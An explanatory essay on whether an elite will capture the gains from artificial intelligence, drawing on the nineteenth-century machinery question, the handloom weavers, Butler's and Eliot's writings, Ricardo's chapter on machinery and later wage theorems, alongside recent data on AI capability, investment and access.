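# Who would own the gains from artificial intelligence: predictions of elite capture from the nineteenth century to today

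## What it means for an elite to capture the gains from machines

Elite capture occurs when a small group takes most of the gains from a technology, whether as income, wealth or political power. In arguments about machines, that group is whoever owns or commands them. Critics of the first British factories meant the mill owners and the landowners who sat in Parliament. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) mean investors, the founders of AI companies and, in some versions, rulers who could govern with machines in place of soldiers and officials. The worry includes several predictions, only some of which came true in the nineteenth century, so each needs to be considered separately when judging whether it applies to AI.

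### The machinery question

The "machinery question" was the British debate in the first half of the nineteenth century over what machines were doing to the people whose work they took over. Much of it concerned cotton. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795 machines had cut that to 300 hours, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). People still wove by hand at home, so cheap yarn raised the demand for weavers, and for some twenty years weavers (many of them former spinners) earned well. Then factory owners brought in power looms. Britain had about 2,400 of them in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. A handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, and weavers had no booming neighbouring trade to move into, as spinners had. Power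 looms may not explain the whole fall, because there were still few of them in 1820 compared with some 240,000 handloom weavers.

The Luddites, textile workers who took their name from a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. The government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. Supporters of machinery included radicals as well as manufacturers. Thomas Paine, quoted in Social Europe's *Death To Machines?*, called every labour-saving machine "a blessing to the great family of which we are part". David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the time, held a similar view until he changed his mind in 1821. Berg (1982), in *The Machinery Question and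 the Making of Political Economy 1815–1848*, describes opinion as divided at all levels of society, and traces how this division developed into the rival creeds of liberalism and socialism by the 1840s. Wilson, in *J. A. Hobson and the machinery question*, points out that the debate went beyond wages to the effects of machinery on the whole of human life.

### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" includes a comparison with that period. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under one of his more concrete tests, AI would probably qualify if it could do, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. The definition concerns AI's effects on the world,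 so it does not require a human-like mind or even every human skill.

In late 2026 the abilities of AI are growing much faster than its measured effect on the economy. The evaluation group METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human testers take. On its original set of tasks, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the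 results useful.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, also find small effects on jobs and productivity so far in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, though use of AI is growing rapidly. They completed most of their analysis in June. Claims about who will own the gains are therefore mostly forecasts.

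Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. Five companies (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020, and projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion. As these costs outgrow their cash, the companies increasingly lease from property developers, infrastructure funds and private equity investors, so the company that runs an AI model may not own the building and chips it uses.

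### Income, wealth and the shares of each

A barber shop illustrates most of the vocabulary. *Labour* is the work the barbers do. *Capital* is everything productive that people can own and accumulate, such as the shop's chairs and scissors, or factories, software and data centres in other businesses. The economist Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* uses "capital" for everything productive besides labour, but *land* is better counted separately, because nobody can build more of it when its price rises.

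Suppose the shop earns £100,000 a year after paying for supplies and replacing worn equipment. The barbers receive £60,000 in wages, the owner of the equipment receives £30,000, and the landlord receives £10,000 for the site. These yearly amounts are *incomes*. The *labour share* is 60 percent and the *capital share* is 30 percent. Economists make the same division for whole countries. Trammell, who counts land as capital, reports that the capital share in the developed world has historically moved between 20 and 40 percent.

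*Wealth* is what a person owns at a given moment, minus debts. If the equipment would sell for £200,000, that sum is part of the owner's wealth, while the £30,000 it brings in each year is income. A barber with a good wage but no savings has income but no wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Economists define *rent* as income from owning something whose supply cannot grow. The landlord's £10,000 is rent because there is only one plot on that corner. A barber with the town's only licence would also collect rent, from a protected market position. In an example from Trammell, a few people own all the oases in a desert and earn high incomes because water is scarce. Any one of them gains by digging another well, but if they all dig, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises. Their combined income then shrinks, and everyone who drinks the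 water benefits.

The *real wage* is what a wage can buy. If pay rises by 10 percent and prices by 20 percent, the real wage falls by about 8 percent. A parliamentary committee of 1835 measured the handloom weavers' real wage in food. It calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a week's income would buy, and averaged the four figures. The average was 281 pounds in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

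The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It equals the average income gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. If half of a large population shares all the income equally and the other half gets nothing, the Gini is 0.5. Trammell puts the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Shares in public companies are even more concentrated. The wealthiest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of them, and the poorest half own 1 percent. If capital's share of income rose, most of the gain would therefore go to a small number of people, unless ownership also changed.

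### Four claims inside one fear

Someone who says that an elite will capture the gains from AI may mean any of these:

1. Owners will take a larger share of income.
2. Owners will take most of the increase in income.
3. Everyone else will become poorer in absolute terms.
4. Owners will gain political control.

In a hypothetical economy of two people, one works and the other owns the machines. Better machines raise output from 100 to 1,000 units of goods, and the worker's share falls from 60 percent to 20 percent.

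| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 60 | 200 | 140 |
| Owner | 40 | 800 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |

The owner's share has doubled, from 40 to 80 percent, and the owner has taken about 84 percent of the increase in output. The worker is still more than three times as well off as before, so owners can take most of the gains without making workers poorer. The worker's income is the labour share multiplied by output. When output grows tenfold, that income falls only if the labour share drops below a tenth of its old level, which here is 6 percent. That could happen, but it is a much stronger prediction than a falling share and needs its own argument.

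Owners can gain a larger share of income without taking most of the increase. If an owner's income goes from 10 out of 100 to 40 out of 200, the owner's share doubles, but the worker takes 70 of the extra 100. An owner who keeps 80 percent of a growing total takes most of the increase with no change in share. The only firm connection between the two measures is that if output grows while everyone else gets poorer, owners must have taken more than the whole increase, and their share must have gone up.

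The worker's 200 in the table buys more of what machines can multiply, but not more of what they cannot. If the two people in the table bid for the same stretch of coast, the worker now has 20 percent of their combined spending power, down from 60 percent. However, some gains never appear in anyone's income. *Consumer surplus* is the value buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it, and a cheap or free service can create a great deal of it. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) disputes the charge that the boom is only "of, by and for oligarchs" and compares it to the internet, citing estimates of large gains to consumers from online shopping. Consumers can gain in this way even if owners take a larger share of income. People who disagree about the AI boom are often defending different claims on the list.

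Recent American history looks like a milder version of the pattern in the table. *What happens to the weavers?*, in Knowable Magazine, reports that real household income rose by 165 percent in the highest income group and by 38 percent in the lowest between 1981 and 2021. These figures compare income groups, not owners and workers, but here too the gap widened without the lowest group becoming poorer.

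Historians disagree about how labour's and capital's shares of income changed in industrial Britain. Allen (2009) calculates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by only 12 percent. He calls this period *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who described the stagnation in the 1840s. By his figures, labour's share fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20 percent to over 40. The pattern then ended, and between 1840 and 1900 the real wage grew by 123 percent, faster than output per worker. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, a later survey (Allen 2021), again describes the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840, with wage inequality rising.

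Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes Allen's finding that labour's share of income fell. The share equals the real wage divided by output per worker, but only if the wage is adjusted by the prices of what the country produces. Allen had adjusted it by the prices of what workers bought. The difference mattered because manufactured goods such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper, so a wage might buy much more cloth but hardly any more bread. With the correction, labour's share rises from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44.4 percent. Profits still rose from 17.2 percent of national income in 1770 to 31.3 percent in 1860, but the gain came from landlords' share. Crafts had annual estimates of output and prices that did not exist when Allen wrote in 2009, so his account of the shares deserves more weight.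 Both agree that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than their output for decades.

If Crafts is right, the capitalists of the Industrial Revolution took their larger share from another elite. The average worker did not become poorer on either account, but handloom weavers plainly did, so an average for everyone outside the elite can hide the ruin of a whole trade.

Income and political control can shift at different times. Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832, and landowners dominated the political system even as rents fell as a share of national income. Factory owners gained economic power before they gained a political voice. Workers had neither the vote nor a legal right to bargain together, which Acemoglu and Johnson regard as critical to why they did not share in the early gains. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in August 1819 to support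 political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal also list income distribution and decision-making power as separate challenges.

Whoever controls the government can still decide how the money is divided. In the two-person economy, a 25 percent tax on the owner, paid to the worker, would leave them with 600 and 400. A worker who can vote might get that tax passed, but one who can't vote keeps the original 200 only as long as it suits the owner. In a *concentration of power*, where a few people make decisions that others cannot check or reverse, nobody else could do much if the owner took that 200 away.

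Owners could gain in several ways. They might buy intelligence directly, as they now buy machines. Machines might replace workers, or leave them employed but with less say over how they work. Capital might take a growing share of income, and large fortunes might compound from one generation to the next. Landowners could charge for what machines cannot reproduce, AI companies could hold monopolies, and rulers might no longer need the population.

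## Machine intelligence as an ability that money buys

Most early stories about thinking machines describe machines that rule people or make them useless. A few passages, though, describe a machine that costs money and makes its owner more capable than other people. The English writer Samuel Butler wrote the most detailed of these, and he meant at least part of it as a joke.

### Butler's two theories

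Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 he wrote a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, the *Press*, under the name Cellarius. The letter, "Darwin among the Machines", is collected in his *Canterbury Pieces*. He wrote that machines were improving far faster than animals and that people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that man would one day be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and that the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and breed them. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed. In this letter, the machines themselves are the masters. Butler wrote that more men every day were "bound down as slaves to tend them", but he did not say who employed those men.

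Two years later, back in England, he sent the *Press* an article with the opposite theory. He called it "Lucubratio Ebria", roughly "drunken late-night thoughts". It was a mistake, he now wrote, to "animalise" machines, because they are extra limbs that people add to their own bodies. But some people cannot afford the limbs. Butler therefore looked for the main varieties of the human race "among the rich and the poor" and not among different peoples. A rich man in New Zealand could go to England whenever he liked by attaching part of a steamship to himself, while a poor man had only his legs. The Rothschilds, a family of bankers, were "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen". (Thirty years later H. G. Wells turned rich and poor into two actual species in *The Time Machine*.)

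### The two treatises in *Erewhon*

Butler used both theories in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed its machines. The narrator translates two Erewhonian treatises, one attacking machines and the other defending them, which appear in Standard Ebooks' *The Machines*. The first persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy their machines.

The attacker fears rule by machines and complains that many people seem ready to accept it. They argue that most of mankind will put up with any arrangement that gives them better and cheaper food and clothing, and that it would be foolish to refuse such benefits merely because others gain more. The "others" here are machines, but a worker whose pay rises while his share of income falls could argue the same way. The attacker rejects this argument and expects the country to share his horror and destroy its machines. He comes close to the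 subject of owners only once, when he says that a train driver obeys his masters because they give him food and warmth, much as an engine runs on coal and water. He then asks whether those masters have any will of their own, but the narrator leaves out the answer because he finds it obscure.

The defender argues that man is a "machinate mammal" whose tools are extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a notebook holds part of the memory. These limbs can be hundreds of miles from the body, and people can share them. A train is a giant foot that five hundred people own at once, if they can pay the fare. A person's powers therefore include everything he can set in motion, so the defender classes men by horse-power and names each class after the number of limbs its members can command at any moment. That number depends on a man's money, and "none but millionaires" have the full set.

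His examples include mental as well as physical powers. Bankers and merchants can speak across the country in a second by telegraph, while the poor wait days or weeks for the same news. A rich man can also add a special train to himself and go where he pleases, which a poor man cannot do.

None of this worries the defender. His one serious fear is that machines will make men's powers too *equal*, so that weak people survive and pass their weakness on to their children. He never reconciles this with what he says about millionaires, but both could be true. Cheap machines such as umbrellas protect nearly everyone from the same hardships, while expensive ones give a few people abilities that nobody else has. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) attributes the worry about equal powers to Butler himself. In the novel, a character voices it, and Butler treats that character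 with a good deal of irony, so it is weak evidence of what Butler thought.

### How far Butler was joking

Butler explained the machine chapters to Darwin in a letter, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, calling the theory that machines would supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He had first developed it "for mere fun", and had put it in the novel to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurd claim plausible. His hidden target was a work of theology, Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736).

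Butler does not mention the theory of limbs in the letter, and he seems to have taken that one more seriously. In Standard Ebooks' *Preface to the Revised Edition*, written almost thirty years after the novel came out, he recalled that the theory of limbs had led him to his later theory in *Life and Habit*, which he still thought "quite sound". He sent another letter, in Darwin Online's *Darwin among the Machines*, with an article that was evidently "Lucubratio Ebria", since he quotes a line from it. The article opens with a glass of hot whisky, but Butler told his correspondent that he had drunk tea while writing it and had written hardly a sentence "without deliberation".

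Butler's satire is heaviest when he ranks the rich above the poor. He compares the respect that poor people show the rich to the reverence a dog feels for man, and solemnly calls it a legitimate feeling. In the 1865 article he then admits that these sentences are "open to question". He adds that a thousand-horse man is more highly organised than a one-horse man but no better, and that strength of will can count for as much as horse-power. He is mocking people who mistake wealth for merit, but in the 1860s steamships and telegraphs did give real powers to those who could pay for them. Butler noticed the inequality, but he did not campaign against it. Monti (2024), in *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction*, doubts that even his lines about men in "bondage to the machines" were a protest against capital's control of technology.

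### Eliot and Mitchell

George Eliot took up the same two theories in 1879, in the short dialogue "Shadows of the Coming Race". Butler thought she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of evolving machines, points out that she knew the science well enough to have reached the same ideas on her own.

In Eliot's *Shadows Of The Coming Race*, the narrator has watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold coins and reject the light ones, and he fears that the human race will invent itself out of work. His friend Trost answers that machines are only more powerful limbs and will always need people to run them. The narrator replies that machines may learn to repair and reproduce themselves, and that natural selection will then remove mankind. He predicts an elite, but only as a stage on the way to extinction. By the time such machines arrive, he expects everyone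 to have degenerated except "a few of the rare inventors, calculators, and speculators", who wear out their nerves trying to keep up and die out too.

Eliot may not have believed any of it. Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reads the dialogue as a parody of how people argue about the future, with both speakers as targets. The narrator says that "nobody really holds" his premises.

In May 1879 the *New York Sun* printed Mitchell's *The Ablest Man In The World*, an unsigned story in which a thinking machine puts one man above everyone else. A Swiss watchmaker called Rapperschwyll improves Charles Babbage's calculating machine until it can reason from facts to conclusions without error, then puts it into the skull of an eleven-year-old boy from a Moscow asylum. The boy becomes Baron Savitch, who goes from poverty to a reported forty million rubles and is said to have unlimited influence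 with the Czar. Rapperschwyll expects him to be "master of the world" within ten years. An American named Fisher gets the baron drunk, unscrews the top of his head, and drops the mechanism into the Atlantic to save "the liberties of two continents".

Rapperschwyll argues that a slightly better mind can bring enormous power. Napoleon, he says, was only a little abler than the men around him, yet that lead let him overrun Europe, and anyone who surpassed Napoleon by the same margin would have ruled the world. The theory is crude as history, but it fits winner-take-all contests decided by a small advantage. It also depends on there being only one such machine, because a second baron working for Austria would have been a serious obstacle to the first.

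Of these writers, only Mitchell presents a man made powerful by a machine as a danger, and the danger is conquest. The gap between rich and poor has little to do with it, since Savitch starts with nothing and never pays for his brain. Butler described that gap and treated it as a joke. His attack on machines and Eliot's dialogue both express a fear of the machines themselves.

### From bought ability to larger fortunes

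Butler described money buying ability and Mitchell described ability earning money, but neither connected the two ideas, which combine easily into a loop. If a rich person can buy ability that a poor person cannot, and that ability earns more than it costs, then inequality of wealth becomes inequality of ability, which widens the inequality of wealth.

Suppose an AI adviser costs £2,000 a year and raises the return on its owner's savings from 5 percent to 8 percent. Before the fee, someone with £1 million gains £30,000 a year from it, while someone with £10,000 would gain only £300 and so doesn't buy it. The adviser is worth buying only for people with more than about £67,000. After 25 years the larger fortune has grown from 100 times the smaller one to almost 200 times, even though nobody cheated and both savers were offered the same price.

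If the price falls to £100, anyone with more than about £3,300 gains by paying it. Both fortunes then grow at nearly the same rate, and the richer saver stays roughly 100 times as rich. The gap in pounds still widens, but bought ability adds almost nothing to it. A high price for intelligence is therefore not enough to sustain the loop. Those who spend more must also keep getting a better return than those who spend less. If the first £100 buys nearly all the useful advice, a millionaire has little reason to spend the next £100,000.

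This example leaves out Butler's horse-power. Two people may use the same AI model at the same price per task, but if one can afford to run only a single copy and the other a thousand, the second commands far more work. How much that matters depends on what they need done, since a thousand copies would greatly help a company with a thousand products to design but add little for someone with one letter to write.

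### Access to AI models

AI companies sell ability in tiers. In 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT free with limits on use, for $20 a month with higher limits, and for $200 a month with even higher limits and access to its most powerful settings. Businesses can also pay by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so those with large budgets can use the models much more. The top subscription cost $2,400 a year, which is a lot for most households but very little compared with what rich people already pay lawyers and financial advisers.

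The price of any given level of ability has fallen very quickly, far faster than the prices of telegrams and steamship tickets ever did. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. At that rate, an ability that only the rich can afford becomes nearly free within a few years.

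AI use still rises with income. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that use of its Claude models per working-age person was about 0.7 percent higher in countries where income per person was 1 percent higher. By that pattern, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that use was growing faster in poorer countries. Within the United States, a Pew survey from early 2025 found that about half of adults with a university degree had tried ChatGPT, against 18 percent of those with no education beyond high school. ChatGPT had a free version, so price cannot be the main reason for that difference. None of these figures measure how much anyone gained from using the models.

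People who cannot pay for the best models can also use open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. The largest need expensive computers, but any company with the hardware can sell access to these models, which also limits what the leading developers can charge. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best models overall.

For many purposes, a delay of some months hardly matters. A student who wants algebra explained needs only a model that is good enough, and it does her no harm that a banker has a better one. The delay matters more in a contest, such as a lawsuit or a stock trade, where the other side's ability counts against you. On METR's original tasks, the length of task that the best models can manage has recently doubled about every four months. At that pace, a model eight months behind the best would manage tasks only a quarter as long.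 Falling prices do not close this gap, because the best models keep improving while the others catch up. If Rapperschwyll was right about small leads, a permanent lead of a few months could be worth a great deal to whoever holds it.

Some of the best models are not for sale. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release anything so good at mathematics for several months. Laboratories also give some models only to chosen customers. They may have good reasons, since a model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. But while anyone with enough money could have Butler's full set of limbs, even a millionaire cannot buy a model that its developer withholds, so the advantage goes to the developer and those it chooses to give access.

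## Machines that replace workers

Steamships and telegraphs let rich men do more. A machine can also do work that its owner used to pay people for, and the owner may then gain at their expense. David Ricardo worked through a case of this in "On Machinery", a chapter added in 1821 to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

### The opinion Ricardo gave up

Ricardo had believed that labour-saving machinery was good for everyone, apart from the trouble of moving workers and capital between trades. The first person to use a new machine would make large profits until competitors copied it and the price of the product fell to its new cost. Landlords, capitalists and workers would then all gain as consumers. Wages would not fall, because the capital that had employed the workers still existed and its owners would want to use it. If better machinery let the same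 workers make four times as many stockings, but people wanted only twice as many, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs, and the owners would use the same capital to hire them to make something else. Acemoglu and Johnson note that as late as 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

By 1821 Ricardo still believed that machinery benefited landlords and capitalists, but he no longer believed this of workers. He wrote that he had wrongly assumed that a country's gross income, meaning everything it produces in a year, rises whenever its net income does. Net income is the part left for landlords and capitalists after they pay for labour. An employer cares about net income, so he will adopt a machine that protects or raises it even if gross income falls. Ricardo concluded that the workers' fear of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error".

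Nobody has established exactly when Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. He had rejected a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore suspect that events persuaded him. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on poor relief while handloom weavers' pay was collapsing.

### A machine that costs its owner nothing

In Ricardo's example, a capitalist who farms and manufactures necessities has a capital of £20,000. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 is a stock of food and necessities that supports his workers for a year. He pays them £13,000 in wages, which they spend on the stock. During the year they produce new necessities worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 of that, which is his 10 percent profit on the £20,000, and starts the next year with a stock worth £13,000 again.

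One year the capitalist puts half the men to work building a machine at their usual wages, so nobody has lost anything yet. The other half produce necessities worth £7,500. The machine is also worth £7,500, so the capitalist is as rich as before, but only the necessities can support workers. After he takes his usual £2,000 from them, £5,500 is left to support labour.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Each later year |
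|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine, at the start | none | none | £7,500 |
| Fund for wages, at the start | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

From then on, the machine and a smaller workforce need to produce only £7,500 worth of necessities a year to replace the £5,500 and pay the £2,000 profit. If wages are unchanged, the capitalist now employs about 42 workers for every 100 he had before. His profit is still £2,000, but it has risen from 13 percent to 27 percent of the necessities produced. Workers can therefore become much poorer even when the owner's income does not rise.

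Ricardo's capitalist makes the same £2,000 profit after building the machine as before. Ricardo argued that he would still gain, because the £2,000 would buy more as goods became cheaper. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, found a set of assumptions that reproduces Ricardo's numbers and also gives the capitalist a motive to build the machine. The machine works only on land better than the worst in use. The capitalist, a farmer, expects extra profit from it, but once the machine is in use, the landlord can raise the rent by the same amount. The capitalist's profit ends up unchanged, more than half the workers lose their jobs, and the landlord keeps the gain.

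Total employment then depends partly on how landlords spend the money. In the same reconstruction, if they spend an extra £8,250 a year on luxuries made entirely by hand, the luxury trades take on as many workers as the farm dismissed. If making the luxuries also takes machinery, total employment may still fall. Ricardo had seen that workers have an interest in how the rich spend. A landlord who buys fine furniture employs the people who make it, but one who keeps servants employs both the servants and the people who make their food and clothing. He thought workers should prefer the second landlord.

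Ricardo did not expect machinery to ruin workers permanently. He explained that he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but that real inventions arrive gradually and owners mostly pay for them out of new savings, not out of the fund for wages. He thought cheaper goods would also make it easier to save, and the new savings would soon employ more people than the machine had displaced. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad, where it would employ no British workers. But in a letter of June 1821 he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, there would be no demand for labour.

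### Wicksell and Samuelson

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell thought that Ricardo had stopped his calculation too early. Dismissed workers compete for jobs, so wages fall. Lower wages make the old labour-intensive methods more profitable, and employers who still use them hire the workers displaced by machines.

Wicksell imagined ten equal estates, each with 100 labourers earning 500 shillings a year. Each estate produces 100,000 shillings' worth of goods, half of which goes to the landowner. One landowner then finds a method that needs only 50 labourers. His estate's output falls to 77,500 shillings, but his income rises from 50,000 to 52,500. The 50 dismissed labourers look for work and push the wage down to 450. The other nine estates hire five each, and the landowner with the new method rehires the remaining five. Everyone has a job again, and total output is slightly higher than before.

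In *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, Samuelson (1988) sided with Ricardo. Ricardo assumed that wages cannot stay below what a family needs to live on, because the working population shrinks until wages recover. Samuelson showed that, on this assumption, a profitable invention can raise owners' income and still reduce total output, because fewer workers are left. Wicksell's own numbers illustrate this. If 500 shillings is the least a labourer can live on, the wage cannot fall, and every landowner gains by changing to the new method. The last column of the table gives the figures for this case.

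| | Before | Wage can fall | Wage cannot fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers employed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wage (shillings) | 500 | 450 | 500 |
| Total wages | 500,000 | 450,000 | 250,000 |
| Landowners' income | 500,000 | 551,500 | 525,000 |
| Total output | 1,000,000 | 1,001,500 | 775,000 |

The disagreement was about the bottom row. In both cases the labourers lose and the landowners gain, and in Wicksell's case the landowners take all the extra output plus 50,000 shillings that used to be wages. Wicksell thought an invention that opened up new natural resources, such as water power, could instead raise wages at the expense of rent. He also accepted that wages might fall below subsistence. If landowners had to support everyone anyway, he thought, they would do better to let wages fall and make up the difference with poor relief than to keep wages high and feed the unemployed. Humphrey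 (2004), in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change*, describes Wicksell's view as optimistic, provided that workers also get a share of the profits.

Poverty is no longer expected to shrink the workforce in rich countries, so Wicksell's version fits them better. But minimum wages and unemployment benefits also put a floor under pay, so some of the loss appears as unemployment.

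### When new technology cannot lower the average wage

The usual modern reply to Ricardo begins with cheaper goods. If machines cut the cost of a product, its price falls, its buyers have money left over, and they spend it on other things that people have to make. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, set out to discover what has to be true for this reply to work. They proved three results:

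1. The *average* real wage rises if the price of investment goods, such as machines and buildings, does not rise relative to the price of consumer goods.
2. Even if that condition fails, at least one type of worker gains.
3. If workers can move freely between occupations, so that the gaps between their wages stay fixed, every type of worker gains.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in an economy with one product and one kind of worker. Under competition, whatever the owners of capital and the suppliers of materials do not receive goes to labour:

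*wL = F − X − (r + δ)K*

Here *w* is the wage, *L* the number of workers, *F* output, *X* the cost of materials, and *K* the value of the capital. Each year the owners of capital receive a fraction *r* + *δ* of its value, where *r* is the interest rate and *δ* is the fraction of the capital that wears out. A better technology raises *F*. Firms may then use more machines and materials, but they add them only until the last one costs as much as it produces, so for a small improvement the extra output from these additions is cancelled by their cost. If *r* stays the same, the whole gain from the better technology goes to labour.

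This is a surprising result, and it depends on assumptions that AI might break.

| Assumption | What it means | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | At given wages and prices, new technology never makes anything dearer to produce | Very little |
| Constant returns to scale | Doubling all inputs doubles output | A scarce input besides labour, such as a rare mineral, limits production |
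| Constant interest rate | Capital can grow without a higher return to savers | AI needs more capital than people will save at the current rate |
| Perfect competition | Prices equal costs | AI companies gain the power to charge more above cost |
| Equal spending patterns | Rich and poor divide their spending among goods in the same way | Goods that poor people buy become cheaper more slowly |
| Fixed labour supply | Nobody can manufacture more workers | Machines can do everything a person can |
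| Steady states | The comparison is between economies that have finished adjusting | Adjustment takes decades, or AI never stops improving |

Whether workers gain or lose from an invention depends heavily on the interest rate. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with capital worth 300, of which 5 percent wears out annually. At an interest rate of 5 percent, owners receive 30 and workers 70. An invention then raises output to 103. If the interest rate does not change, workers receive 73. If the rush to build new machines raises the rate to 7 percent, owners receive 36 and workers 67. In this economy, any rate above 6 percent leaves workers worse off than before the invention. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the theorem to the economist Herbert Simon, whose version also needed a constant interest rate.

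Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why technology would permanently raise the interest rate. In standard models, the rate depends on how impatient people are to consume and how fast the economy grows, but Caselli and Manning compare economies that do not grow. This limits their argument if the technology might greatly speed up growth, although faster growth would raise output as well as interest.

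The condition about investment goods has held in the past, because machines have become cheaper relative to most of what people consume. AI could reverse this for a time, because it is already good at producing text, software and advice but much worse at putting up buildings. Caselli and Manning give an example in which the average wage falls because new technology makes capital much more productive in the consumer industries but does not improve productivity in the industry that builds the capital. They describe the example as deliberately artificial. If AI gets as good at making chips and power stations as it is at writing, this problem would disappear.

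Even if every assumption holds, the first result is about an average. Most workers could lose while a minority gained more, and there might be no demand for some types of worker at any wage. The government could compensate them by taxing the winners, if it chose to. In the published version, Caselli and Manning (2019) say only that new technology is "unlikely" to lower wages for all workers. If machines could do everything that people do, labour would no longer be the scarce input, and the model would not apply.

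Caselli and Manning's theorem lets capital grow until its rate of return is back to normal. Ricardo's example falls outside the theorem because his capitalist's total capital is fixed at £20,000, so a new machine has to be paid for out of the fund for wages. Ricardo also expected savings to refill that fund, so the disagreement is largely about how long the adjustment takes. In a model by Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017), robots replace people more easily than older machines do, and only capitalists and skilled workers save. Real wages fall at first and eventually rise, but in the main version of the model the rise can easily take generations to arrive.

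### The weavers and everyone else

Caselli and Manning's third result would have protected the handloom weavers if they could have moved easily to other work, but Acemoglu and Johnson show that there was little other work. In 1820, cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers, fewer than one for every twenty handloom weavers. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

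| Weekly pay in cotton (old pence) | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 240 | 99 |
| Factory workers | 121 | 124 |
| Average | 200 | 108 |

Factory pay hardly moved, so the factories were not bidding for workers. Some weavers also refused better-paid factory work because they disliked the discipline. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers rose by about 30 percent over these years, which probably pushed pay down too. By 1830 their weekly pay had fallen to 75 pence. Handloom weavers outnumbered factory workers in cotton until 1833, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*.

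Cotton grew from about 1 percent of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent in 1811–1813, and successful factory owners made huge profits. Cheap cloth benefited everyone who bought it, but clothing was a small part of a working family's spending, so the savings did little to create jobs elsewhere.

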